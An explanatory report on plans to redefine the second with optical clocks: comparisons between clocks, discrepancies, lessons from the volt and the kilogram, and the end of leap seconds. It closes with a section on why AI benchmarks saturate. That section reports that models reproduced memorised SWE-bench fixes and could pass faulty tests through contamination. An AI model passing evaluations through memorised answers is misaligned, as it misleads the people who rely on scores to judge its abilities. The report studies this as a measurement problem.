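The percentages are a committee's judgements, and the underlying clock results are more informative. In November 2024, aluminium was the only atom for which two institutes had clocks within the limit of 2 parts in 10^18, and the criterion requires three. Metrologists had not completed any of the three same-transition comparisons or five ratios that the agreement criterion requires.

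The six ancillary conditions require only reasonable progress and a commitment to continue. They are reliable optical clocks, reliable links between clocks, the use of optical clocks to help steer national versions of UTC, continued work on optical clocks and caesium fountains after the change, commercially available optical clocks, and better time signals for users. No manufacturer offered a suitable optical clock in 2022.

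### Carrying a frequency from one clock to another

The easiest comparison is between clocks at the same site. In *An Al⁺ clock with 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ systematic uncertainty and its frequency ratios*, Dawel, Kramer and colleagues (2026) compared PTB's aluminium and strontium clocks. Each clock measured its atoms' frequency against the same silicon cavity, a pair of mirrors at a very stable distance that keeps a laser steady. Because the measurements were simultaneous, dividing one result by the other cancelled the cavity's fluctuations. After about 17 hours of data, random noise contributed only 2.4 parts in 10^18 to the uncertainty.

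Optical fibre is the best way to compare clocks in different cities. One laboratory sends laser light through the fibre to another, where a comb relates the light's frequency to that of the local clock. Vibration and temperature changes stretch the fibre and shift the light's frequency, so the receiving laboratory sends some of the light back, and the sender measures the round-trip shift and corrects for it. Europe's network has its hub in Paris, with links of 1370 km to PTB in Braunschweig, 1023 km to INRIM in Turin and 785 km to Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL). In *Coordinated international comparisons between optical clocks connected via fiber and satellite links* (Lindvall, Pizzocaro and colleagues, 2025), the fibre contributed less than one part in 10^18 after about 17 minutes of averaging.

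Where there is no suitable fibre, laboratories use navigation satellites to compare clocks. Each laboratory records the phase of GPS signals relative to its own time signal, which comes from a hydrogen maser, a microwave oscillator that can run continuously for months. Subtracting one laboratory's record from the other's removes most of the satellites' errors and leaves the difference between the two masers. Each laboratory also measures its optical clock against its maser, so the two optical clocks can be compared through the masers.

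Lindvall and colleagues put the uncertainty of the satellite link at 10^-15 divided by the number of days of unbroken measurement, or 2.2 parts in 10^17 after 45 days. Reaching 5 parts in 10^18 would take 200 days, but metrologists have tested the formula only up to about 100 days. The actual uncertainties are larger because optical clocks sometimes stop and the less stable maser fills the gaps.

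Laboratories on different continents therefore can't meet the agreement criterion by satellite, and in 2022 no other link between continents was good enough either. They can instead compare a transportable clock with one laboratory's clock, then take it to the other laboratory and repeat the measurement there. Dimarcq and colleagues consider this the best immediate prospect for worldwide comparisons. Weyers reports that transportable clocks in Germany, Japan and China have worked at accuracies of around 5 parts in 10^18. In 2023, clocks from Japan and Germany travelled to laboratories in Britain and Germany for a joint campaign.

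### Correcting for height

Since one centimetre of height changes a clock's rate by about one part in 10^18, every comparison needs a correction for gravity. Near the Earth's surface, the relative difference in frequency is

g × h / c²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h the difference in height and c the speed of light.

The aluminium and strontium clocks at PTB differ in height by about 12.6 metres, which requires a correction of 1.376 parts in 10^15. This is 275 times the 5 parts in 10^18 that the agreement criterion allows. But Dawel and colleagues surveyed the height difference by levelling and measured local gravity, so they know the correction to 6 parts in 10^19, equivalent to about 6 millimetres of height.

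Correcting for gravity is harder between distant laboratories, because geodesists must calculate the gravitational potential at each clock relative to a common reference level near sea level. Satellite data have a resolution of 200 km or worse, so geodesists refine them with gravity measurements on the ground and levelling to the clock. For the European clocks that Lindvall and colleagues compared over long distances, this left an uncertainty of 2.4 to 3.0 parts in 10^18 per clock, equivalent to two to three centimetres of height. The combined gravity uncertainty for two such clocks is about 3.5 parts in 10^18, which is much of the 5 parts in 10^18 allowed.

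### Ten clocks in six countries

In June 2025, Lindvall and colleagues published the largest comparison so far. For 45 days from 20 February 2022, laboratories in Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Britain and Japan ran ten optical clocks, two of which used different transitions in the same ytterbium ion. Fibre connected the French, German and Italian laboratories, and satellites connected all six countries. The British laboratory had to rely on satellites because parts of its fibre link in London and Paris were missing.

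The group reported 38 frequency ratios, four of which had never been measured directly before. The best comparison at a single site, between an indium ion clock and a ytterbium ion clock, had an uncertainty of 4.4 parts in 10^18. Ratios measured over fibre had uncertainties of 2 to 3 parts in 10^17, mainly because of the clocks themselves. Most ratios measured over satellite links had uncertainties of 1 to 4 parts in 10^16.

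Several results disagreed by more than these uncertainties allow. Ratios involving the Italian ytterbium clock differed by about 4 parts in 10^16 between the satellite and fibre links. The fault was probably in the equipment that distributes signals within INRIM. Staff tested that equipment over the following months, but the fault had disappeared and they never found its cause. If the group had had only a satellite link, it might well have blamed the clock.

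The frequency ratio of the French and German strontium clocks should have been 1. When compared over fibre, the clocks differed by 1.46 parts in 10^16, about seven times the uncertainty. The satellite link gave almost the same difference, but its uncertainty of 1.2 parts in 10^16 was too large to show that anything was wrong. The French clock's ratios with other clocks were also off, and its frequency scattered more than expected, so Lindvall and colleagues suspect that it ran slow by up to 2 parts in 10^16. They also suspect that the German clock was off by a few parts in 10^17.

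All the ratios involving Finland's strontium-ion clock differed from the reference values by a little over 2 parts in 10^15. The ratios agreed with other recent measurements, which suggests that the official recommended frequency for the strontium ion was wrong by about twice its stated uncertainty. That frequency was based almost entirely on a single earlier measurement against caesium.

### Closing the loop

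Researchers can check frequency ratios against each other. For clocks A, B and C, the ratio of A to B multiplied by the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C. If it doesn't, at least one of the three ratios is wrong.

Lindvall and colleagues' data contain such a loop. They measured an indium/ytterbium-ion ratio of 1.973 773 591 557 215 789 and a ytterbium-ion/strontium ratio of 1.495 991 618 544 900 659. The product of these ratios is 2.952 748 749 874 860 919. They also measured the indium/strontium ratio directly and got 2.952 748 749 874 860 909. The two values differ by about 3 parts in 10^18, well within the uncertainty.

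The loop closes even though its strontium clock is the German one that the group suspects, because the clock's error cancels. Let a, b and c be the relative errors of clocks A, B and C. The measured ratio of A to B is then wrong by a − b, that of B to C by b − c, and that of C to A by c − a. These always sum to zero, whatever the errors are. A loop that uses the same three clocks at the same time therefore tests the combs, the links and the arithmetic, but not the clocks.

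The loop tests the clocks only if at least one ratio comes from a different clock or a different time. In 2023 Pizzocaro and colleagues remeasured the ytterbium-ion/strontium ratio using the German ytterbium-ion clock and NPL's strontium clock, and obtained 1.495 991 618 544 900 560. With this value, the product is 2.952 748 749 874 860 723, and the loop fails to close by 6.3 parts in 10^17, nearly four times the combined uncertainty. If the other clocks had not changed, the gap is the difference between the errors of the two strontium clocks. Its size and direction fit the German strontium clock having run slow by a few parts in 10^17 in 2022.

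### Fitting all the measurements at once

The published ratios form many overlapping loops, and a joint working group of the consultative committees for time and for length fits them all together. The unknowns are the frequencies of the transitions, and each measurement gives an equation relating two of them. There are far more equations than unknowns, and no set of frequencies satisfies all of them exactly. The working group therefore uses least squares, which in its simplest form means choosing the frequencies that minimise

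Σ (measured ratio − fitted ratio)² / u²,

where u is the uncertainty of each measurement. Precise measurements thus count for more.

The 2021 fit used 105 measurements, 33 of them ratios between optical clocks and 72 against caesium. It also included 483 correlations, because ratios that share a clock also share its error, and treating them as independent would count the same evidence several times. Lindvall and colleagues found 242 correlations among their 38 ratios.

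A least-squares fit can show that measurements conflict, but not which one is wrong. For the loop that failed to close by 6.3 parts in 10^17, least squares spreads the gap over the three ratios in proportion to the squares of their uncertainties. Ignoring correlations, more than four fifths of the adjustment would fall on the ratio with the British strontium clock, whose uncertainty is 15 parts in 10^18. Only about a tenth would fall on the indium/strontium ratio, which has a stated uncertainty of 5 parts in 10^18, although it involves the clock that was probably at fault. Least squares adjusts the ratio with the smallest stated uncertainty the least, which is reasonable only if other laboratories have checked that uncertainty.

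### The trouble with strontium

BIPM's *Projets de résolution* (2026), the draft resolutions for the CGPM's October meeting, mentions inconsistencies but doesn't list them. The largest well-documented one concerns strontium.

In early 2025, NIST and the nearby institute JILA in Boulder, Colorado, repeated measurements of the frequency ratios between aluminium, ytterbium and strontium clocks that they had made in 2018 and published in 2021. Aeppli reports that both ratios involving strontium had changed by about one part in 10^16, or 14 times the combined uncertainty. The aluminium/ytterbium ratio had changed by 1.6 parts in 10^17, or 2.4 times its combined uncertainty. Comparing three clocks allowed the group to trace most of the change to the strontium clock or the equipment that delivers light to it, which would have been impossible with only two.

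The group had noticed the problem in test runs in 2024, so it checked the 2025 measurements with unusual care. To test the equipment, it sent light from JILA to NIST, through NIST's frequency comb, back to JILA by another fibre and on to a point just before the strontium atoms. The returning light's frequency was correct to about 2 parts in 10^19. The corresponding test in 2018 had left out the equipment at JILA. The group also changed conditions such as the temperature or the magnetic field in one clock at a time, while the other two ran normally, and checked that its corrections still worked. Gravity can't explain the problem, since one of the laboratories would have had to rise or sink by about 90 centimetres.

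Measurements elsewhere support the new values. Dawel and colleagues' aluminium/strontium ratio differs from Boulder's 2021 value by 8.6 times the combined uncertainty, but from its 2025 value by only 1.2 times. Pizzocaro and colleagues compared the Italian ytterbium clock with the British strontium clock, and their ratio also agrees with the new Boulder value but not the old one. The earlier Boulder results were probably wrong, though nobody has found out why. The German aluminium/strontium result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because PTB had to correct its strontium clock for the laser problem afterwards.

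This episode is a good argument for waiting. The 2021 fit, which included the old Boulder results, gave a ytterbium/strontium ratio with a stated uncertainty of 1.3 parts in 10^17, but that ratio differs from the new Boulder value by one part in 10^16. If the CGPM had redefined the second in terms of strontium in 2022, laboratories with ytterbium clocks would have used a frequency derived from the 2021 ratio. If the new value is right, their seconds would have been wrong by about one part in 10^16, which is no better than a caesium fountain.

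In the 2025 measurements, the ytterbium/strontium ratio still varied from day to day by about 3 parts in 10^18 more than random noise can explain. In 2018, this unexplained variation was about 11 parts in 10^18.

### How close the agreement is now

Pizzocaro and colleagues' 2023 campaign compared seven clocks in four countries over 65 days. It produced the first agreement below one part in 10^17 between independently built optical clocks in different countries. The ytterbium-ion clocks at NPL and PTB differed by 7.1 parts in 10^18, with an uncertainty of 7.7. That uncertainty exceeds the required 5, mostly because of random noise. More averaging would have brought it below 5, but only just, because the uncertainties of the two clocks and their gravity corrections alone come to 4.9 parts in 10^18.

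Clock comparisons have since improved further. Senaviratne (2026), in *Development of a Second ¹⁷¹Yb⁺ Ion Optical Clock at NPL*, reports that local and remote comparisons with NPL's clock now reach an uncertainty of 5 parts in 10^18. All three new Boulder ratios have lower uncertainties, as do a ytterbium/strontium comparison over 1350 km of fibre and one with a transportable clock, both from 2026.

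The criterion requires agreement between institutes as well as small uncertainties. For each of five different ratios, two institutes must obtain the same value, and institutes must also agree in three comparisons of the same transition. PTB's confirmation of the aluminium/strontium ratio is valuable but doesn't count, because its uncertainty of 1.4 parts in 10^17 is too large. Dozens of good measurements can therefore do little to meet the criterion.

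### Optical clocks have to keep world time first

The remaining weak point is TAI. Averaging hundreds of clocks makes it steady but doesn't guarantee that its second has the right length. National laboratories therefore measure the length of TAI's second with their best clocks and send BIPM the results, called calibrations.

Optical clocks supply few of these calibrations. According to Weyers, nine optical clocks at eight institutes had supplied 161 calibrations by April 2025, more than ten years after the first. Over the last twelve months of that period they averaged one every two months, compared with 7.5 a month from caesium fountains. The criterion requires three a month for a year, but by November 2024 no month had included three optical calibrations of the required accuracy.

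The difficulty is keeping the clocks running, since they are more than accurate enough. Laboratories are linked to TAI by satellite, and Dimarcq and colleagues put the uncertainty of that link at roughly 5 × 10^-15 divided by the number of days the clock runs. Over ten days that is 5 parts in 10^16, and even a perfect clock couldn't be compared with TAI more precisely. Over thirty days it falls to 1.7 parts in 10^16, if the clock doesn't stop too often. Weyers urges laboratories to run their clocks for at least 20 days with few interruptions, and hopes for better satellite links and commercial clocks.

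If the definition changed before optical clocks could do this regularly, BIPM would still depend mainly on caesium fountains to keep TAI's second at the right length. Those fountains would now be secondary representations of the second, so the uncertainty of caesium's measured frequency would be added to their own, and TAI could become slightly less accurate just after the redefinition. To check for this, the criterion also requires a trial calculation of TAI that treats optical clocks as primary standards and caesium clocks as secondary ones.

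The draft resolution gives TAI as its example of an unmet criterion and calls it realistic to meet the outstanding criteria by 2030. This seems fair for TAI, since one Japanese ytterbium clock ran 80 per cent of the time for half a year and a German ytterbium-ion clock ran unattended for two weeks with almost no interruption. But supplying monthly calibrations takes staff and money, and the same few laboratories must also rebuild their clocks, compare them with others and track down the remaining discrepancies.

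## When is a unit changed, and how do users cope until then?

Only the CGPM can redefine a unit, so even if laboratories met every criterion tomorrow, the second would stay the same until the CGPM voted to change it. Its delegates represent the states that have joined the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty, and normally meet every four years. Between meetings, the eighteen members of the CIPM prepare the decisions, relying on the specialists in the CCTF for anything to do with time.

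For the October 2026 conference, the CIPM wanted draft resolutions by October 2025 and final texts by January 2026, so that governments would have them nine months ahead. If the 2030 conference follows the same schedule, metrologists will have to agree on the new definition by about the end of 2029. A proposal that misses that deadline will have to wait for the next conference, which would normally be in 2034.

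### From the first roadmap to the conference of 2026

The CCTF published its first roadmap for the new second in 2016. In 2020 it set up a task force, which asked users what they needed, drew up the criteria and compared the options. In 2022 the CGPM endorsed the result in a resolution that encouraged the CIPM to propose an atom, or a group of atoms, in 2026, with the aim of adopting the new definition in 2030.

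The CIPM missed the first date for a decision. In June 2025 Noël Dimarcq, the president of the CCTF, told the CIPM that it couldn't make a major decision in 2026 because there was no consensus on the option or the atom. He still wanted the updated roadmap to include a shortlist, which at that point had two or three atoms for a single-atom definition and one group for the alternative. If the field couldn't agree on even a shortlist in 2026, he doubted that it would converge by 2028, and he thought outsiders would conclude that it wasn't ready.

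The draft resolution that BIPM published in January 2026 names no candidate atoms. It records that there is still no consensus and that some mandatory criteria are unmet. It calls on the CIPM to work towards proposing a new definition, and the date it would take effect, to the 2030 conference. Delegates discussed the future of the second at their meeting in Versailles from 13 to 15 October 2026, as 罗 (2026) reported in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, and the caesium definition remains in force.

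The target for redefining the second is still 2030, but the choice of atom may now come only shortly before the final vote. The plan in 2022 left four years between the two, which laboratories could have used to build and compare clocks of the chosen kind. Dimarcq's conference abstract in *Special Session* (2026) keeps the 2030 target on condition that metrologists reach a consensus and meet all the mandatory criteria. Since the choice has already slipped by four years, and agreement between clocks showed little measurable improvement between 2022 and 2024, 2034 looks at least as likely as 2030.

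### Waiting for a better clock

One argument for waiting is that a better clock may turn up just after the CGPM has made its choice. Something like this happened with the metre. In October 1960 the CGPM replaced a platinum-iridium bar with 1 650 763.73 wavelengths of an orange line in the light of krypton-86. The first laser had started working five months earlier. Within about a decade physicists had lasers with far more reproducible wavelengths than krypton's, and measurements of the speed of light were limited by the krypton definition, which laboratories could realise only to about 4 parts in 10^9. The definition was replaced after 23 years. The same conference also adopted the astronomical second, although a caesium clock had been running since 1955, and that definition lasted seven years.

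The worry is reasonable because optical clocks are improving quickly. Since 2018, the record for lowest uncertainty has passed to a different atom six times, most recently to lutetium, which isn't even an approved secondary representation of the second.

A definition that is soon overtaken can still be a large improvement on the one before it, so the harm is easy to exaggerate. Suppose the CGPM chose strontium in 2030 and lutetium clocks then turned out to be ten times better. A laboratory with a lutetium clock would have a clock better than the unit, as the best laboratories do today. But it might realise the second with an uncertainty of about 5 parts in 10^18, limited by strontium clocks and the measured lutetium/strontium ratio. That is about fifty times better than the 2.6 parts in 10^16 that the link to caesium now allows. Similarly, the krypton metre was a large improvement on the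 bar, and few people would have been better off if the CGPM had kept the bar until 1983.

A stronger reason to wait is that the new definition could contain an undiscovered error, like the one in Boulder's earlier strontium ratios. Changing the unit twice would also mean that governments have to check their laws and institutes have to revise their procedures twice.

On the other side, caesium limits the accuracy of world time however good optical clocks become. Laboratories also have to pay for both fountains and optical clocks, although a new definition wouldn't end this soon, since under the roadmap they would keep the fountains running. A target date gives institutes a reason to fund dull but necessary work such as monthly calibrations, but not if the date keeps moving. Users whose instruments are too precise for the official unit may also start using an unofficial one, as electrical laboratories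 did for 29 years with the CIPM's approval.

### The volt outside the SI

Until 2019 the SI defined the ampere through the force between two infinitely long parallel wires one metre apart. The volt followed from the ampere and the units of mechanics. Laboratories can only approximate this set-up, and could realise the volt from the definition to a few parts in 10^7 at best.

Meanwhile physicists had discovered two quantum effects that make much more reproducible standards. A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. When microwaves of frequency f shine on it, it produces a voltage

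V = n f / K_J,

where n is a whole number and K_J, the Josephson constant, equals 2e/h. Here e is the charge of the electron and h is the Planck constant. The quantum Hall effect does something similar for resistance. A thin sheet of electrons, very cold and in a strong magnetic field, has a resistance of R_K / i, where i is a whole number and R_K equals h/e².

Two Josephson standards typically agree to about one part in 10^10. But converting a frequency into volts requires a value for K_J, which nobody knew in SI units to better than parts in 10^7. At first, countries chose their own values. The American value differed from the one most other countries used by 1.2 parts in 10^6, so laboratories using different values reported slightly different voltages for the same battery.

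On 1 January 1990 laboratories around the world adopted common values on the CIPM's recommendation:

K_J-90 = 483 597.9 GHz per volt and R_K-90 = 25 812.807 ohms.

The American voltage standard moved by 9.3 parts in 10^6 that day, and most others by 8.1. The CIPM did not change the SI definitions. It treated the two values as exact for comparing and calibrating instruments, so in practice there were two volts, and nearly all precise work used the one outside the SI. Anyone who needed a result in SI volts had to add an uncertainty of 4 parts in 10^7.

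The gap closed on 20 May 2019, when exact values for e and h came into force. This also made K_J exact, at about 483 597.8484 GHz per volt, which is 1.07 parts in 10^7 below the 1990 value. Because voltage is calculated by dividing by K_J, all voltage values rose by the same proportion, and a standard that had supplied exactly 10 volts now supplied 10.000 001 07. Resistance values rose by 1.8 parts in 10^8. The CGPM (2018) resolutions abrogated the 1990 values along with the earlier definitions of the base units.

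The volt changed by about a quarter of the uncertainty that the CIPM had attached to its 1990 value, so the original estimate was sound. The change was still a thousand times larger than the disagreement between good Josephson standards. Calibration laboratories had to correct their reference values on the day it took effect, while people with ordinary voltmeters could ignore it.

Time laboratories, facing the same problem, compare clocks through frequency ratios. When they need results in seconds, they use secondary representations, which belong to the SI and so carry the uncertainty of the link to caesium. They could instead have declared strontium's frequency exact by agreement, as electrical laboratories did with K_J, and quoted results in a "strontium hertz" outside the SI.

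The 1990 constants also stayed fixed while knowledge of their true values improved, so the volt's users had 29 years of stability and then one visible jump. The CIPM keeps revising the recommended frequencies, so users of optical clocks get small corrections along the way and should face no accumulated gap when the second is redefined.

### The disagreement that delayed the kilogram

Until 2019, the kilogram was the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder that BIPM keeps near Paris. Over a century, its official copies drifted from it by around 50 micrograms, or 5 parts in 10^8, and nobody could tell whether the copies or the original had changed. Metrologists planned to define the kilogram by fixing the value of the Planck constant, h, instead, but they first had to measure h in terms of the existing kilogram.

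Two very different experiments could do this. In a Kibble balance, the operator runs a current I through a coil in a magnetic field until the force on the coil supports a mass m. The operator then moves the coil through the same field at speed v and measures the voltage U that this generates. Combining the two steps gives

m g v = U I,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The Josephson and quantum Hall effects supply the electrical side, which is therefore proportional to 1/(K_J² R_K). Substituting 2e/h and h/e² turns this into h/4, so the balance relates a mass to the Planck constant. The other experiment uses a nearly perfect sphere of silicon-28. Its volume and the spacing of atoms in the crystal give the number of atoms in it, and h follows from that number through relations that physicists know to better than one part in 10^9.

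In 2013 the consultative committee for mass set its conditions for the change. At least three independent experiments, including both types, had to give consistent values of h with uncertainties no greater than 5 parts in 10^8, and at least one had to reach 2 parts in 10^8. The experimenters had to compare their masses with the prototype as directly as possible. The committee also wanted laboratories to test the procedures for passing the new kilogram on to users.

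Getting the measurements to agree was the hard part. NIST's balance produced a value in 2007 with an uncertainty of 3.6 parts in 10^8, and an international group working with silicon spheres reached 3.0 parts in 10^8 in 2011. Both uncertainties were within the limit of 5 parts in 10^8, but the values differed by 18 parts in 10^8, nearly four times their combined uncertainty. That difference amounts to 0.18 milligrams per kilogram.

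The CGPM announced in 2011 that it intended to fix h, but in 2014 it judged the data still not robust enough. The delay was worth it, because if the CGPM had fixed h in 2011 at the value then recommended, which lay between the two results, the kilogram would have differed by about 88 micrograms from the one it adopted seven years later. Good laboratories compare kilogram masses to within a few micrograms, so they would have seen the error as soon as they had better measurements of h.

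More measurements settled most of the dispute. Canada's metrology institute rebuilt a balance it had acquired from Britain and got a result close to the silicon value. NIST built a new balance, and its results moved towards the silicon value too. By 2017 the best measurement from each of the three groups had an uncertainty of about one part in 10^8, but the highest and lowest differed by 7 parts in 10^8, well outside their stated uncertainties. The task group that recommends values for the fundamental constants enlarged the uncertainties by a factor of 1.7 and calculated h to one part in 10^8. Delegates from 60 countries voted for the change in November 2018, according to NIST's *Historic Vote Ties Kilogram and Other Units to Natural Constants* (2018). The change gave the prototype's mass, previously exact, an uncertainty of 10 micrograms.

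Some disagreement remained after the vote. In principle, any laboratory with a Kibble balance or a silicon sphere can now realise the kilogram on its own. When laboratories first compared their realisations after 2019, their results differed by more than the stated uncertainties allowed. If each laboratory had passed its own result on to customers, the same weight could have been assigned noticeably different masses in different countries. The consultative committee therefore introduced a consensus value, an average based on recent comparisons, and all laboratories adjust their results to it. The first consensus value took effect in February 2021. It differed from the scale based on the old prototype by 2 micrograms and had an uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

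The arrangement is still in place. In BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting*, the minutes of a March 2026 meeting, the bureau's director describes mass measurement as still "transitioning from an artefact-based definition". Only a limited number of laboratories, including BIPM, can realise the new kilogram independently, and it is unclear how many countries will keep funding this in the long term. The committee for mass keeps discussing what should follow the consensus value.

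The kilogram is the best argument for taking the agreement criterion seriously when redefining the second. The CGPM redefined the kilogram when the uncertainties were small enough but the experiments had not fully converged, and users have needed a negotiated average ever since. Timekeepers would have it easier in one respect, because BIPM already combines the world's clocks into TAI every month. But if optical clocks disagreed by parts in 10^17 after the switch, averaging them would carry the error into TAI without revealing which clocks were right.

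### Why the leap second went early

In October 2026 the conference did not redefine the second, but it brought forward the end of leap seconds by eight years. UTC runs at the rate of TAI, but since 1972 timekeepers have inserted 27 leap seconds to keep it within 0.9 seconds of time based on the Earth's rotation. Computers often handle the extra second badly. *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (许, 2026) reports that the 2012 leap second crashed Reddit and other websites and disrupted the booking system of the Australian airline Qantas, stranding passengers.

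In 2022 the CGPM decided to allow a larger difference between UTC and the Earth's rotation in or before 2035, which would have ended leap seconds in their present form. The Earth's rotation then sped up, and experts at a workshop in March 2025 estimated a 30 per cent chance that timekeepers would have to remove a second from UTC (a negative leap second) for the first time by 2035. In the draft resolution, BIPM warns that critical infrastructure is largely unprepared for this and that preparing would cost industry about as much as the millennium bug did.

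Some large computing companies already use their own methods to avoid the sudden jump of a leap second, such as spreading it over several hours. Because the methods differ, the companies' clocks disagree with one another during the adjustment, and they run at a rate that doesn't match the SI second. BIPM also feared that further delay would drive some organisations to abandon UTC for the time signals of a satellite navigation system.

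On 15 October delegates voted to end the adjustments from 20 May 2027 and to let the difference between UTC and the Earth's rotation grow to as much as 3600 seconds, which should be enough for several centuries. Dimarcq told the CIPM in March that most member states' representatives had wanted the change as fast as possible, according to BIPM. Some equipment will take longer to adapt. Certain radio stations broadcast the difference in a code that only covers −0.9 to 0.9 seconds. Under the proposed update they would keep sending the fraction of a second in the old code, and users would get the whole seconds another way. The radio regulators have given stations until 2040 to adapt.

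Ending leap seconds doesn't change the length of the second, so the CGPM had no measurements to wait for. The limit of one hour is a convention that needs to be large enough, and another five years of research would hardly have improved it, while delay was getting more dangerous every year. Delaying the redefinition of the second by a year does little harm, because caesium still serves nearly everyone well, and each year of clock comparisons can expose an error that would otherwise affect the new unit. The CGPM's two decisions are consistent if one weighs the harm of waiting against what could be learned in the meantime.

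### Running the old and new standards together

Metrologists usually start using a better standard years before it enters the definition. In 1964, for example, the CIPM named caesium as a temporary standard for measuring time and assigned it the frequency it still has, while the astronomical second remained the official unit. Similarly, the CGPM recommended a value of 299 792 458 metres per second for the speed of light in 1975, then made that value exact in 1983 and used it to define the metre.

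The table compares these cases with the next definition of the second. The last column gives the relative uncertainty in matching the new unit to the old one, except for the volt, where it gives the step that laboratories had to make.

| Unit | Use of the better standard before the change | New definition in force | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Caesium, as a temporary standard from 1964 | 1967 | 2 × 10^-9 |
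| Metre | Lasers, with an agreed speed of light from 1975 | 1983 | 4 × 10^-9 |
| Volt | Josephson standards, with an agreed constant from 1990 | 2019 | 1.07 × 10^-7 |
| Kilogram | Almost none outside the experiments that measured h | 2019 | 1 × 10^-8 |
| Next second | Optical clocks, as secondary representations since 2006 | 2030 at the earliest | 1.9 × 10^-16 |

The kilogram has had the most trouble since its redefinition. Before 2019, laboratories used Kibble balances and silicon spheres to measure a constant, and hardly anyone had used them to supply customers with kilograms. Josephson standards, by contrast, had been in daily use for decades, so electrical laboratories only had to change a number in 2019. Optical clocks are between these two cases. They have had official status for twenty years but still contribute to TAI only occasionally. The requirement that they calibrate TAI every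 month for a year is the part of the roadmap that would spare time laboratories the kilogram's difficulties.

Old standards also stay in use after they stop defining a unit. BIPM still keeps the metre bar and the prototype kilogram, and krypton lamps remained on the official list of ways to realise the metre after 1983. Caesium will matter much more than any of these did. Most high-accuracy commercial atomic clocks use it, and industry has no optical replacement as reliable and affordable. Caesium fountains also provide an independent check on whether TAI has kept its rate through the switch.

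National laboratories will have to do most of this double work. The BIPM minutes record a proposal to donate an optical clock to the bureau between 2028 and 2031, but the bureau has neither the facilities nor the expertise on site to run one.

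## How do AI benchmarks saturate, and how are they retired today?

No treaty covers AI benchmarks, and no body like the CGPM decides when to replace one. Anyone can publish a benchmark, and it matters for as long as AI companies and independent testers report scores on it. They usually stop because the best systems all score close to the maximum. Faulty tasks lower the highest achievable score, so systems reach it sooner. Scores also lose their meaning when developers train new systems on data that includes the tasks.

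### Too little room at the top

A score is an estimate with an uncertainty, much like a measured frequency. If a system can solve a proportion p of all tasks of a certain kind, its score on a random sample of n such tasks has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose two systems each score about 97 per cent on 500 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 0.76 percentage points. Assuming the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 1.1 points. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that one system is better therefore needs a gap of about 2.1 points, but a score of 97 per cent can rise by only 3 points.

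Chance errors are larger in the middle of the scale. At 50 per cent, the standard error of the difference between two systems' scores is 3.2 points, but a better system can score up to 50 points higher. As scores approach 100 per cent, the room for improvement shrinks much faster than the error.

Suppose that ten of the 500 tasks, or 2 per cent, are faulty, for instance because the answer key is wrong. A system that makes no mistakes would score 98 per cent, one point ahead of a system at 97. That gap is about one standard error, and confirming it would take about 1,900 tasks. A system could score above 98 per cent only by matching errors in the key, either by luck or because its training data contained them.

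Testers can do somewhat better by comparing the two systems task by task, since both took the same test. Both fail the ten faulty tasks, so those tasks can't distinguish them. The weaker system, which is still excellent, fails five more tasks that the perfect one solves, and only these five separate the two. If the systems were equally good, all five differences would favor the same system one time in sixteen, so the result is still inconclusive.

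### Tests that reject correct answers

Real benchmarks can have far more faults than this. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether an AI system can repair software. Each task comes from a problem that users reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system gets the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works and whether the rest of the code still works.

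Many of the original tasks were unfair or unclear, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task. It published 500 of the tasks that passed in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), calling them a "human-validated subset". Companies soon reported scores on this subset for almost every major model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months.

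OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4 per cent. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests calls a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One task's description, for instance, covers only one of the three bugs that its tests check.

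Those 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest attainable score would be 83.6 per cent, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. The standard error of the difference between two systems at that level is 2.5 points. The limit may be a little higher, because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be passable. Even so, the benchmark had almost no room left for improvement, although about a fifth of the scale appeared to remain.

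Tests can also be too lenient and accept a repair that doesn't work. Models pass tasks with such tests, so the audit, which covered only tasks that a model often failed, would have missed most of them.

### Answers in the training data

Developers train language models on vast amounts of public text and code, and SWE-bench's problems and repairs are public. A model trained on a repair may reproduce it without being able to work it out, a problem researchers call contamination.

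OpenAI first noticed this problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail from the software's published release notes, that the parameter was probably added around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three reproduced material from some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced another task's description and fix from little more than its ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them to the models, OpenAI had a further model check the most serious cases for such leaks.

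This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it gives no corrected score, so it is unknown how much of the rise to 80.9 per cent came from this exposure.

Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. When the tests require a name that the task description omits, a model that has memorised the fix passes where a good programmer would fail. As scores approach the ceiling, they therefore depend increasingly on memorisation.

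### A study of sixty benchmarks

Earlier studies described how benchmark scores level off but gave no numerical test for saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) proposed one and used it to measure how common saturation is. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports in which developers presented new models between January 2022 and November 2025, added widely cited ones from the research literature, and kept the 60 text-based benchmarks that had usable public scores. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, its size and who wrote the tasks.

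They call a benchmark saturated if the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest observed. They call it stagnated if the top systems are indistinguishable but far from any ceiling, since a new kind of model might spread the scores out again. Neither definition depends on human performance, because systems can all beat humans and still differ measurably from one another.

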